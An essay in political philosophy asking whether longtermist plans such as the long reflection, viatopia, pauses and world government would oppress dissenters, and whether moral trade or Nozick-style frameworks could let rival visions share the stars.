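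Sometimes acting and waiting both have irreversible effects. Governments that delay cutting greenhouse gas emissions can avoid spending money they will never get back, but the planet warms in the meantime, and that may be irreversible too. In such cases, the argument for keeping options open is only a reason to count the options lost by acting and by waiting, not a general reason to wait.

### What the sum leaves out

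These calculations leave out the 15% and the 5%. The 80% could work out that waiting is worth 82 without considering whether anyone objects to their vision. They could then wait a hundred years, find that they had been right, and expel the 15% from the Earth without feeling they had done wrong.

Adding a penalty for overruling people would not solve this. Suppose the penalty is 15. If the 80% impose their vision now, they get 60 − 15 = 45. If they wait and then impose whichever vision turns out to be right, they get 82 − 15 = 67. Waiting is still better by 22, so the penalty has no effect on when they should act. It would matter only if the 80% also considered never imposing a vision. Even then, a large enough gain would outweigh it. If the right vision were worth a million, a penalty of 15 would make almost no difference. But someone who thinks that people have a right not to be driven from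 their homes would not accept driving them out for any gain, however large.

A project's supporters also have to answer the two arguments differently. The option value argument depends on how likely the 80% are to be wrong, so a reformer who wants to answer it has to show that the project can correct its mistakes. The oppression argument applies even if the 80% are right, because it concerns the standing of the people they overrule. To answer it, she has to show that nobody holds unchecked power over the dissenters, or that the dissenters have no reasonable complaint.

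### Where the two arguments come apart

Britain imposed its rule on Iraq after the First World War, but that rule was, at least officially, temporary. The League of Nations' covenant described the peoples it placed under such "mandates" as not yet able to stand by themselves, and Britain was supposed to govern Iraq only until it could. Many Iraqis rebelled in 1920, and Britain put the rebellion down with troops and aircraft. Iraq became independent in 1932, although Britain kept air bases there. Although the deaths were irreversible, the form of government could be changed, so the option value argument gives little reason to object to the mandate as a constitution. It might even favour a temporary imposition as a way to test whether something works. The Iraqis who rebelled did not find foreign rule acceptable just because it was supposed to end eventually.

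The case for keeping options open can apply even where the oppression argument does not, as with the last known stocks of smallpox virus. Two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, hold them, and the World Health Assembly has repeatedly put off destroying them, partly because scientists may still learn something from them. If everyone now alive agreed to destroy them, and everyone born later agreed too, the decision would overrule nobody. But if a related virus appeared and researchers needed the samples, everyone might regret the decision they had supported. Scientists may one day be able to build the virus from its published genetic sequence, in which case destroying the samples would remove fewer options than it seems, but would also do less to protect people.

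A project can also be right and still impose itself. Suppose the 80% know that their vision is the best and have nothing left to learn, so committing now yields 100 and waiting yields 90. The option value argument then favors committing now. But the 15% still live on the Earth, and Rawls would still deny that the truth of a doctrine entitles citizens to enforce it on others. Abolitionists could override slaveholders because they were right about what people may do to one another, whereas the 80% would be right only about which life is best.

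People can all agree on something and be wrong. In December 1799 George Washington fell ill with a severe throat infection and asked to be bled, which was a standard treatment. His doctors bled him several more times, and by most accounts removed well over a third of his blood. He died that night. The infection might have killed him anyway, but the bleeding probably did not help, and nobody forced it on him. If a whole society willingly committed itself to a mistake like this, the oppression argument would not apply, because there would be no dissenters to oppress. The option value argument would be at its strongest, because people who all agree are unlikely to look for evidence that they are wrong.

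In practice, the two arguments often support the same institutions. Mill's classic argument in *On Liberty* is that people who silence an opinion lose the chance to correct their error if the opinion is right, and lose the clearer understanding that comes from arguing with it if it is wrong. He also wanted different "experiments of living", so people could see how each way of life worked out. By this reasoning, the 15% are worth protecting because they may know something the 80% do not. Their farms would show the 80% what an unaltered life is like, and their criticism would make the investigation more reliable.

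But this protects dissenters only while they are useful, so relying on the majority's curiosity for safety is much like relying on its kindness. The 80% might decide that one village is enough to study, and clear the rest. After recording the villagers' lives in great detail, they might decide that they no longer need even that one. Once the investigation was over, they would have no further reason to keep anybody.

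### Is planning the far future like colonising it?

One argument for preserving options starts from a worry about oppression. Longtermists care about events much further ahead than most people do. If actions today can have permanent effects, longtermists may have far more influence over the far future than everyone else. The ordinary people who live in that future may find that somebody settled its main features long ago without asking them. If advanced AI arrives soon, this may happen within the lifetimes of people alive today.

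A longtermist might notice that planning to shape the long-term future uncomfortably resembles the European colonisation of North America. The settlers saw a vast and desirable resource that other people wanted to use differently but were not strong enough to defend, and many settlers believed that their own way of life would be better for everyone. Telling people about the plan would not remove the resemblance. If European rulers had announced their intentions to the peoples of North America, given them some guns to copy and waited two centuries before invading, it would still have been a conquest. But if everyone with such scruples stopped planning for the long term, people without them would shape the future. The proposed solution is that longtermists should put preserving options for later generations ahead of achieving any particular vision of their own.

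The comparison with settlers is imperfect. North America already had inhabitants, with homes and laws, whereas the people of the year 3000 don't exist yet. Settlers could also have stayed in Europe, but no generation can avoid affecting the next one. People shape their descendants' lives without planning to when they leave them a warmer planet or a large national debt. The objection therefore has to be to influence that leaves later people much less able to live as they choose, not to all influence.

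Understood this way, the argument is fairly strong for people who don't exist yet. Nobody can ask them what they want or give them a vote, so leaving them able to decide is about as close as we can come to respecting their wishes. Jefferson thought each generation was entitled to decide for itself, whether or not the previous one had made a mistake. In a line that Forethought quotes, he called enforcing a law beyond 19 years "an act of force and not of right". He was making the oppression argument on behalf of future people, though his remedy of letting laws expire would also keep their options open.

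*Longtermism and the Ethics of Intergenerational Meddling* compares two ways of caring about the future. An architect fixes the structure that other people will live in, whereas a gardener tends the soil without knowing exactly what will grow. The essay argues for the gardener's approach, partly because nobody knows what future people will want and partly because the choice ought to be theirs. If somebody discovered exactly what life people in the year 3000 would enjoy most, the first reason would no longer apply, but the second still would.

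For people alive now, the inference is much weaker. Colonisation was wrong because the colonisers took people's land and ruled them without their agreement, and a coloniser who was keeping his options open could do both. Britain's temporary mandate in Iraq is one example. Another is a government that drives a people off their land and leaves it empty while deciding how to use it. The government keeps all its own options open but takes away those of the people who lived there.

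So it matters whose options stay open. A reader of *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* says that the argument works best when the options are his own, since humanity may choose the opposite of what he would. He imagines machines that want to turn the universe into paperclips but first pause to consider whether the paperclips should be green or blue. The pause keeps the machines' options open, but it would not reassure anyone else. In the same way, the 80% could spend centuries comparing versions of their own vision without considering whether the 5% should have somewhere to go.

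Preserving every option would also be a mistake. Most people would gladly deny their descendants the option of bringing back tuberculosis or slavery. Unlike a rule against all permanent decisions, concern for the people affected can explain why. Nobody's way of life depends on tuberculosis, and slavery itself closes other people's options. This suggests that the colonisation argument supports a narrower principle than preserving options in general, namely that planners should leave other people, including those born later, able to choose how they themselves will live.

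Living people can also speak for themselves, so good intentions about their future are no substitute for their agreement. The 80% could leave every star untouched for a thousand years because they were unsure how to use them, and still deny the 15% secure title to their own land.

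## Would keeping options open itself override those who want to act?

The 5% in the example have built a ship and want to leave the solar system. If everyone else agrees to leave the stars alone until people know better what to do with them, somebody would have to stop the launch. The 5% would then be dissenters from a project that its supporters adopted to avoid committing humanity to one vision.

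### The long reflection and viatopia

The best-known proposal for waiting is the long reflection, a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out what future to aim for before doing anything irreversible. Ord's *The Precipice* makes it the second of three phases. People would first reach "existential security", where the risk of an existential catastrophe is low and stays low, then reflect, and then set about achieving humanity's potential. Security has to come first because even a very low yearly risk makes catastrophe practically certain if the risk never falls, as the EA Forum post *What is existential security* points out. Ord puts the risk for this century at about one in six. If every century were as dangerous, humanity would have about one chance in 80 million of surviving a 10,000-year reflection.

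Ord would not forbid all change in the meantime. He thinks people should be fairly confident of the broad shape of their goal before they take any bold step they may be unable to undo, such as genetically improving human biology or letting people adopt a wide variety of new biological forms. He also guesses that existential security needs only a bare minimum of binding international rules, enough to keep people in one or two countries from endangering everyone.

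*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill imagines ten billion people spending 10,000 years, or perhaps a million, debating what is valuable. He compares this to a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another half a billion years, so 10,000 years is at most 0.002% of the time left, and a million years is at most 0.2%. AI systems could supply arguments, but people would make the judgements. He thinks it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it.

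MacAskill prefers an intermediate position, which he calls viatopia, to a final destination. A viatopia is any society that is well placed to reach a nearly ideal future, even if nobody there yet knows what that future would be. The long reflection is one version of it. In his Forethought essay on viatopia, he compares it to the education of a teenager who doesn't yet know what she wants to do, and to lost travellers who climb to higher ground to look around. Rawls used "primary goods" to mean things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests a similar list for whole societies: material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and very low levels of catastrophic risk.

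He adds some conditions that would help a society steer. A wide variety of futures should remain possible. People should be able and willing to reflect on their values, better arguments should win over time, and decision-making should help people get what they value. Finally, the arrangement should be stable, with structures that "cannot be easily overturned". He calls the list provisional.

Few people would object to avoiding war, but the steering conditions suit some people much better than others. A mother who believes that God has already revealed how to live may not want anyone to encourage her children to reconsider that belief. If she joined a movement to replace viatopia's structures with religious ones, she would face obstacles designed to make this difficult.

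Replying to critics who thought *What We Owe the Future* promoted one narrow vision, MacAskill said his primary goal is to keep options open as much as possible and to make moral progress, so that people can work out what kind of future to create. He suggested that longtermists say more clearly what they hope for, and proposed an intermediate goal he hoped almost everyone could accept. Humanity would end war and other obvious harms, reduce existential risk to a very low level, and give everyone a way to deliberate before anyone takes potentially irreversible steps such as settling space. He also suggested a future with room for many visions at once.

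This is a good answer to the charge that he has already chosen humanity's destination. It is less effective against Eric Schliesser's objection, in the Crooked Timber series, that accepting deep moral disagreement means tolerating closed-minded and morally cautious views as well as exploratory ones. The waypoint would also keep the 5% at home. Keeping options open is therefore a wide-reaching project with dissenters and its own vision of the good, which is that people should decide carefully and together before they act.

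### Who would have to wait

In the example, a ban on irreversible steps would stop the 80% from launching their ships, though waiting might serve their own aims if they were unsure of their vision. It would also stop the 5% from leaving. The 15%, who want to live unaltered on the Earth, would get what they want for as long as the ban lasted, so they would have a strong reason to extend it.

A delay that is a small fraction of the Earth's future can also outlast a person's life. A settler aged 40 who has to wait fifty years will probably never go. Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), asks how anyone could expect 500 generations to give up their own interests for people further removed from them than they are from the builders of the pyramids. He quotes the nineteenth-century Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who refused to condemn the living to hold up a floor for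 others to dance on. Stocker considers lengthening human lives so that most participants would see the end of the reflection, but whether to lengthen lives is one of the questions the reflection is supposed to settle.

One participant in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion, thinks people would never accept a ban on treatments that extend life past 120. Governments could hardly impose one until philosophers finished deliberating while also paying for research on Alzheimer's disease. A patient who died under the ban would lose all her options.

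But the 5% may lose less by waiting than they think. Suppose that without a ban the 80% would launch faster ships, leaving the 5% only a 10% chance of finding an unclaimed star, while a century's delay would give their descendants a 50% chance of receiving some stars by agreement. Members who mainly want their way of life to exist somewhere should prefer the delay. A member who wants to go herself would lose her one small chance, and her great-grandchildren's better prospects may not make up for that.

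Waiting may not bring wisdom either. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked MacAskill whether a long reflection might be dangerous if moral progress is a random walk and today's values are a lucky result. MacAskill replied that it isn't generally random, because good arguments have some influence on what people believe, though he thinks that influence is unfortunately weak. *The Long (Self-)Correction* questions whether a shortage of time is the main problem, since people who reason badly may go on doing so. If good arguments have little influence, the delay is harder to justify to the people who lose out from it.

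### A guardian strong enough to make everyone wait

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the burden on impatient people is only part of the problem. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), he argues that irreversible change usually comes from many small choices that push in the same direction. Households bought cars one at a time, for example, and within a few decades whole cities depended on them. People could undo such a change in principle, but only at enormous cost. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or stopping an asteroid. Hanson says this coordination would deserve the name "world government", which is much more than the bare minimum Ord hopes for.

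A defender of the long reflection in the online discussion suggests banning only changes that nobody could reverse even in principle. The reply is that reversibility depends on the resources available, and that with unlimited resources perhaps nothing is irreversible except extinction. Even the 5%'s launch would be reversible if somebody could send a faster ship after them. A short list of banned acts, such as releasing machines that would claim every star, would make it unnecessary to supervise ordinary households. But it would allow slow changes that might close off just as many futures, so a guardian that took its purpose seriously would be tempted to lengthen the list.

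Stocker adds that humanity may have to make some of the biggest decisions before the reflection can begin. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a global government or a single power with all the nuclear weapons, and whether to create either is what people were supposed to reflect on. The EA Forum entry *Long reflection* draws on this to question whether security and reflection can be separate stages. Stocker also thinks that some group will expect to gain by breaking the agreement and reaching the stars first. If everyone knows this, he says, the chance of completing the reflection is zero. That is true only if nobody can detect or stop a launch, but he expects that stopping launches would take authoritarian institutions.

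Hanson also worries that people living under such institutions would not want the reflection to end. After centuries in which philosophical discussion was almost the only permitted source of change, many would see a static world as proper and even ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group, such as the 15% in the example, could keep it going forever by refusing to agree. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson complains that MacAskill overlooks this danger. Hanson grants that more deliberation probably wouldn't hurt, but thinks that a power strong enough to promote it and to limit competition might cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears.

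Hanson has also suggested that a world government might slowly decay. *Will World Government Rot?* compares it to large computer programs, which become so tangled that programmers eventually discard them and start again, and to older firms, which tend to grow more slowly. New programs and firms replace the old ones, but nobody outside a world government could replace it. Hanson presents these as analogies and leaves open whether global institutions are more like ageing firms or like open markets that keep renewing themselves. Decay might help dissenters by bringing down the guardian, but the collapse of the only government would affect the whole world at once.

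In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries instead that a world government could be too competent. He has long promoted futarchy, a system in which people choose the goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. He now fears that a world futarchy with the goal of preserving itself while pleasing its residents might be very good at preventing rivals. Such a guardian might never let the waiting end, although an incompetent one might fail to stop a dangerous project.

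A world government would be especially tempted to restrict space settlement. It might spend centuries controlling population growth and economic competition, only for one independent colony to abandon its rules and outgrow everyone else. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson therefore expects that the authorities would want to ban settlement beyond some manageable distance, and that their reasons would get stronger as technology improved. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* warns that even without space travel, a world government would end people's opportunities to "vote with their feet" by moving to a better-run country.

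Hanson is making predictions about an institution that has never existed, and his arguments are strongest against a reflection that tries to prevent every harmful change. Defenders in the online discussion reply that even an endless reflection would be better than extinction or unrestrained competition among digital minds, and that most human societies before the Industrial Revolution changed very slowly. Neither reply shows that a guardian would give up its power on time.

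### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill recognises part of the difficulty in *What We Owe the Future*. He describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people may need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He thinks leaving everything to competition would not keep options open, because the ideologies that produced the most military power and tried to destroy their rivals would eventually suppress all the others.

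He therefore wants to protect certain forms of free speech, so that better ideas can spread. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, he also supports fairly free migration, and charter cities to try out different laws. He suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market. A video script on the EA Forum calls locking in values such as reason and empathy "a paradox we're happy to live with".

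This is consistent, because a rule that protects debate, unlike a state religion, settles how values may change without settling what they will be. But some of MacAskill's rules come close to settling both. A population limit would block a religious country that hoped to spread its faith through large families, which is one of the few ways a set of values can become dominant without threatening anyone.

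Popper's paradox of tolerance has a similar structure. In a footnote to *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, he argued that tolerance would disappear if it were unlimited, because intolerant people would destroy the tolerant. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, stresses that Popper was not calling for censorship. Popper thought it unwise to suppress intolerant views as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check. He reserved force for people who refused to argue and taught their followers to answer arguments with fists or pistols. Rawls agreed in *A Theory of Justice* that a society should restrict an intolerant sect only when it has good reason to fear for its own security.

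Both paradoxes justify limiting a freedom to preserve it, but a guardian against lock-in has to act on much weaker evidence. A tolerant society can usually wait until a movement threatens someone, and if it bans the movement by mistake, it can lift the ban. If lock-in is permanent, a guardian that waits for proof will be too late, so it has to act on a forecast.

The argument from tolerance would justify stopping the 80% from taking every star, since that would leave others with nowhere to go. It gives no direct reason to stop the 5%, who threaten nobody. A guardian could reply that the 5%'s colony might grow into a threat in ten thousand years, but the guardian could say much the same about almost any group that wanted to leave.

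### Would temporary rules stay temporary?

One remedy is to give new institutions an expiry date, as MacAskill recommends in the Forethought essay on improving the future. Major laws and institutions would lapse after, for example, 20 years unless somebody reauthorised them. The limit could also depend on how much computing people and AI systems have done, because fast digital minds might fit centuries of thought into 20 years.

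Governments have often kept temporary measures that were useful to them. Robert Peel brought back Britain's income tax in 1842 for three years. It still lapses each April unless Parliament renews it, and Parliament always has. The United States Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it repeatedly renewed the other two until they lapsed in 2020.

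Intelsat, the satellite project, is a more hopeful case. MacAskill says that countries other than the United States joined partly because its first agreements were interim. The United States began with about 61% of the votes, but the permanent agreement capped each member's share at 40%. The other members had some bargaining power because they could refuse to sign, and some were already developing their own satellites. Under a worldwide ban on leaving, the 5% could not make similar threats.

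An expiry date also fits badly with a very long reflection. With 20-year terms, a reflection of 10,000 years would need 499 renewals. To have even a 50% chance of lasting that long, it would need each renewal to be about 99.9% certain, which would make the expiry date a formality.

Delaying decisions about space raises the same problem, and somebody might also break the agreement. MacAskill's essay suggests that a new treaty might allow travel beyond the solar system only for science. Restrictions might begin only when the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments that feared distant rivals would gain from extending the restrictions, but the leading country might gain enormously from breaking them, since the Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth.

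MacAskill thinks governments don't take these questions seriously because they consider rapid expansion into space very unlikely within 10 to 30 years. Now may be the best time to agree on a fair rule, because nobody yet knows who will be ahead. The rule could also specify what happens if later negotiations fail. If the ban continued by default, anyone who wanted to keep it could make sure the negotiations failed.

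Another approach is to limit what the guardian may decide. A reader of Hanson's post on decay suggests that a world government should deal with threats to the whole planet, guarantee human rights and leave nearly everything else to others. But limited powers can be interpreted broadly. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between the states, and in 1942 the Supreme Court applied this power to Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer who had exceeded a wheat quota and used much of the crop on his own farm. The Court reasoned that many farmers doing the same would together affect the national market. A guardian could use Hanson's point about small choices to extend its authority in the same way, from rockets to how many children people have.

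*Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) proposes starting with a small step, such as the country that leads in AI pausing its most advanced development for a month. If its leaders decided they needed longer, they could add another month, and later several more. Once AI was as capable as humans and did what its makers intended, the leading country might invite representatives of every country to spend a month writing a constitution. They could adopt a temporary one for a year and then renegotiate it. MacAskill thinks the process might take thousands of years or only a few months. At each step, people would decide with more information and better AI advice than they have today.

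He presents this as the benign version of lock-in escape velocity, in which rulers use each period in power to secure a longer one. One reader, Jacob Watts, replied that under the temporary constitutions, people would lock in the world for longer and longer stretches. He also saw no clear reason why a little reflection should lead people to want more. Another, OscarD, warned that people who want faster progress would see even a short pause as a slippery slope. Being open about the plan might therefore make the first step harder, though he did not think supporters should hide it.

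Much depends on who can renew the pause, and voting rules alone can't protect everyone. Suppose the three groups vote on whether to end a pause on settling space. If a simple majority can end it, the 80% will do so and take everything. If ending it requires 90%, the 15% can keep it forever. A threshold of 82% would stop the 80% from acting alone, but they could offer the 5% a few thousand stars for their votes and then take the Earth from the 15%. Each minority would need a guarantee of what it could keep once the pause ended.

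### Is waiting a lighter burden than one vision?

A ban on irreversible acts would frustrate more people than the 80%'s project would, because it would stop both the 80% and the 5%. But while the ban lasts, the 15% keep their homes and everyone can go on trying to persuade everyone else. If the 80% take everything, the 15% lose the life they already have, and the 5% can never have a star, even if they later persuade the others.

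Schliesser's post quotes a standard from Chandran Kukathas by which the ban seems even less burdensome. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Kukathas argues that people's basic interest is in not being forced to pursue ends they find repugnant, rather than in living the life they would choose. Grounding a ship disappoints its passengers but usually doesn't make them act against their conscience, as altering the 15% against their will would. Exceptions include a settler who believes God has commanded her to leave, or a taxpayer who must help enforce a ban on treatments that could save her child.

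The ban is less attractive by Pettit's standard. If nobody could control the guardian, it would dominate all three groups, including the 15% who liked its decisions. Courts and elected representatives might reduce that danger, but they would have to remain effective against an institution with no rivals.

The comparison also assumes that the ban ends. A permanent ban would give the 15% their vision of the future and deny everyone else theirs, so it would settle the dispute just as a victory for the 80% would. The comparison further assumes that life during the ban is tolerable. MacAskill hopes that humanity would deal with war and poverty first, but if a ban began earlier and held back technology that poor or sick people needed, they might reasonably prefer almost any project that promised to act.

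A narrower rule that only forbade any group from claiming all or most of the stars would override fewer people. The 5% could still leave with enough for their own way of life, and nobody would have to stay on Earth to stop the 80% from making their vision permanent. But the rule would be hard to enforce, because even a small ship could carry machines that copy themselves and claim one star after another. Inspectors could check the cargo before launch, but once the settlers were a thousand light years away, nobody could make them keep a promise to stay small.

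## Could different visions share the future?

If no group is allowed to claim most of the stars, several visions could each have their own place, and none would have to rule the others. MacAskill calls this hope "utopia for everyone". A civilisation that could reach other galaxies might be so rich that people with very different ideals could each get nearly the future they wanted.

If this worked, the second premise of the oppression argument would be false, because one group's success would no longer use up what the others need. Philosophers have developed the idea mostly for communities on Earth, where land is scarcer but people can at least leave.

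### Communities that compete for members

The last part of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* begins with the difficulty of designing a perfect society. *A Framework for Utopia* (2023), the Fraser Institute's summary of the chapter, attributes this difficulty to people's differences, which mean that the world one person would most like to live in is not quite the world anyone else would choose.

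Nozick therefore asks readers to suppose that they can create a world and its people by imagining it. Everyone in the new world has the same power, and may stay or leave for a world of their own. He uses "association" for a world that anyone may leave, and "east-berlin" for one that some inhabitants may not leave. An association is stable if nobody in it can imagine another lasting association that they would rather join.

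Nobody could exploit people for long under these rules. If the creator made himself absolute monarch, his subjects would be better off in a copy of his world without him, and they would all go there together. Any smaller group that could do better alone would also leave. Game theorists use the term "core" for the set of arrangements that no group could improve on for all its members by withdrawing.

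Nozick adds that associations would compete for members much as firms compete for staff. Suppose a village produces 100 with a doctor and 80 without her. If the village offers her 5, another village that needs her just as much can offer 10, and the bidding will continue until she receives close to 20. He concludes that people in a stable association receive what their presence adds, unless all the members prefer some other rule, such as equal shares.

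This reasoning is less comforting for people who need a lot of care. Nozick says that no association will admit someone who takes more from it than she gives. A person too ill to work might be free to leave any community but find none that would admit her, unless somebody chose to support her.

Nozick also admits he has not proved that stable associations exist. Suppose a community of *n* people produces *n*² and shares it equally. Each member then receives *n*, so people in a town of 1,000 are ten times as well off as people in a town of 100, and everyone keeps moving to bigger towns. All of humanity could end up in one community without anyone being forced to join. Where ways of life have strong network effects, free movement may destroy variety instead of protecting it.

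In the real world, communities take the place of imagined worlds, and a minimal state protects people from force, theft and fraud. Communities can be much stricter than the state. A commune could ban private property, and a town could require daily prayer, if the people living there had agreed to do so and could leave. In *The framework for utopia*, Ralf Bader points out two differences from the thought experiment. Moving takes money and effort, so people may stay in a community they dislike. Real communities, unlike imagined worlds, can also interfere with their neighbours. The fact that nobody leaves a community is therefore evidence that it is good by its members' standards only if they could have left easily and nobody coerced them.

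Bader argues that this scheme has room even for imperialistic utopians, who are prepared to force their way of life on everyone. He says they may found a community and run it exactly as they like, and that the state stops them only from conquering others. He accepts that they will still resent the state, and that any set of common rules imposes ideals on people who would have preferred different rules. But an arrangement can in principle satisfy everyone's wishes about their own community, which it cannot do for their wishes about the rules for everybody, because those conflict. The 80% could have a society devoted entirely to one kind of life, but not a guarantee that no other society exists.

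### Islands in a sea of toleration

Kukathas's *The Liberal Archipelago* describes a good society as a group of islands in a sea of mutual toleration. People form and leave communities as their consciences direct, and no central authority has the job of making every community just, because people also disagree about what is just. Some communities may be poor, ignorant and harsh, and may reject liberal values altogether, but Kukathas thinks outsiders should not interfere as long as their members are free to leave.

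This would suit the 15% very well. Nobody could make them teach their children about the advantages of alteration or to change how they run their families. It would also suit a much nastier community, if its members stayed.

But Kukathas's archipelago starts with its islands already in place, and in Nozick's thought experiment people can imagine as many worlds as they like. Neither includes a rule for how many stars each group should get. With a limited number of galaxies, the groups would have to bargain.

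### Moral trade

People who disagree about morality can sometimes make a deal that both sides think improves the world. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. He agrees to stop eating meat if she gives 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they value much more.

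Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. Even opponents can do it. For example, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Their donations would largely cancel out, so they both give the money to Oxfam instead. The deal can still make sense if they disagree somewhat about which campaign uses money better. If Rebecca thinks hers uses it twice as well, she sees the two donations as worth a net $500 to her cause. She should still prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if she thinks a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for her campaign.

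In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, a draft that sets out a formal theory of such deals, Pelc (2025) suggests that even pro-life and pro-choice campaigners could make them. Few people have tried. During the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states to swap votes. In 2000, for example, a supporter of Al Gore in a safe state could vote for Ralph Nader in exchange for a Nader supporter in a closely fought state voting for Gore. In 2012 another site, Repledge, was meant to pair donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before pairing any.

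Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul is keeping his promise to give up meat, and she could ask him for a deposit that he would lose if he ate any. She also needs to know that he would not have given it up anyway, which is much harder to check. Some people might also take up a bad habit in the hope of being paid to stop.

Sometimes neither side will accept the other's first choice, but both may accept a coin toss. Suppose two people can each do 5 units of good by working alone. If they work together on one person's project, that person values the result at 10 and the other values it at 4. Each would rather work alone than help with the other's project, but if they toss a coin to decide which project to share, each can expect 7.

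Whether a deal counts as a gain depends on what would happen without it, which Ord calls the default. If the 80% would otherwise take the whole Earth, an agreement that leaves the 15% a single village in exchange for anything at all makes both sides better off. That improvement gives no reason to think the default was fair.

### A thousand galaxies

Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies and two groups. Group A has 90% of the power and is content with one galaxy. Group B has 10% of the power and wants as many galaxies as possible. If they divide the galaxies in proportion to power, A gets 900 and B gets 100. A could then trade 899 of its galaxies to B, perhaps in return for first choice of galaxy and a promise of peace. B would have 999 galaxies, and A would still have the one it wanted.

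Now suppose that A also wants as many galaxies as possible, and that neither group places any value on a galaxy used in the other's way. Every galaxy one group gains is a loss to the other, so trade benefits neither, and A keeps its 900 galaxies and B its 100.

Many cases would fall in between. In Forethought's essay on convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine one group that cares about bliss and another that cares about wisdom. The two might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. Suppose group A has 900 galaxies, group B has 100, and each counts a mixed galaxy as 80% as good as one of its own. If each puts 100 galaxies into a mixed region, those 200 galaxies are worth 160 to each group. A's total value rises from 900 to 960, and B's rises from 100 to 160.

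The three groups on and around the Earth resemble the first case, except that the powerful group is the one that wants more. If everyone first received an equal share of the stars, the 15% and the 5% would together own a fifth of them. They could trade nearly all of that to the 80% for secure title to the Earth and a few thousand stars. All three groups would then have almost what they wanted, provided that the 80% would accept slightly less than they wanted. But if the 80% could take everything at the start, the others would have nothing to trade.

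### When bargaining fails

Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade or compromise is the most likely way to reach a nearly ideal future. Groups would have several reasons to trade even when technology can advance no further. One group might care most about the solar system and another about distant galaxies, or one might want its share now while another is happy to wait. Advanced AI could make contracts reliable and find deals that people would miss. A minority that cared about the welfare of digital minds could pay everyone else to treat those minds well, if doing so was cheap.

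The prospects for sharing the future are much worse when both sides value each extra galaxy as much as the last and care about the distant future as much as the present. Similar values may not help. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Annie and Bob both care about worship but serve different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie can probably strike a better deal with Claudia than with Bob, because no act of worship would satisfy both Annie and Bob.

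Such unlimited wants may become more common as people get richer and spend more on whatever they never tire of, whether that is creating happy people or building statues of themselves. If group A bargains while it is still fairly poor, one galaxy may satisfy it, but after a few centuries of great wealth it might want all 900. This is a reason not to delay dividing space until everyone has reflected, because waiting could remove an easy solution to the dispute.

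Threats could do more damage than a failure to agree. Suppose Alice does not care about animals and Bob does. She can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her what she wants. Even if he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. In the galaxy example, A could threaten to use its one galaxy for something that B considers 1,000 times as bad as one of B's own galaxies is good. If A carried out the threat, B would value the whole future at 999 − 1,000 = −1. To prevent that, B might give A hundreds of galaxies that A did not want before.

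Bargaining without threats would require a legal system that could distinguish a threat from a refusal to trade. A party that says it will leave its spare galaxies empty unless another party pays is bargaining hard, but it would be making a threat if it said it would fill them with suffering animals. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that all sides would accept such a system or that it would last, and they say they have not studied the problem closely. They add that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so might lose most of what they own to less scrupulous people.

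A majority can also prevent trade by outlawing what a minority wants to buy. If most people see no value in unaltered human life, they might ban it for tidiness or safety, and the 15% who want it could not pay for an exception. Trade also doesn't help a view that nobody with power holds. A dictator might trade with his generals, but the deal would cover only what he and the generals cared about.

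### Goods that everyone values a little

Some things may be worth having only if very many people contribute to them. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), Tom Davidson, MacAskill and Mia Taylor imagine a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulated copies of herself or with something that everyone values, such as happy, flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of her own copies 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations, and doesn't value other people's copies at all.

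If each person acts alone, they all choose copies, and each gets a future worth 1 by her own standards. If they all choose flourishing civilisations, each gets a million galaxies that she values at a thousandth apiece, for a total of 1,000. Fairly selfish people could therefore make the future a thousand times better by their own standards if they acted together. If there are only two groups and they share no aims, trade can at most double what each gets from an equal share.

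But each person would do slightly better still, getting about 1,001, if she filled her own galaxy with copies while everyone else contributed to the shared good. A contract that took effect only if everybody signed would remove this temptation, but a single refusal would void it. If each of the million people had a one-in-a-million chance of refusing by mistake or out of spite, the chance that they all signed would be about 37%. If the contract needed only 90% of them to sign, hardly anyone's signature would make a difference, so each would again be tempted to let the others contribute. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute.

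Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively conclude that power should be widely spread but that governments should be able to tax. They warn against a future in which individuals completely control their own resources, and against one with millions of independent states. Nozick's framework and Kukathas's archipelago could both turn out much like that.

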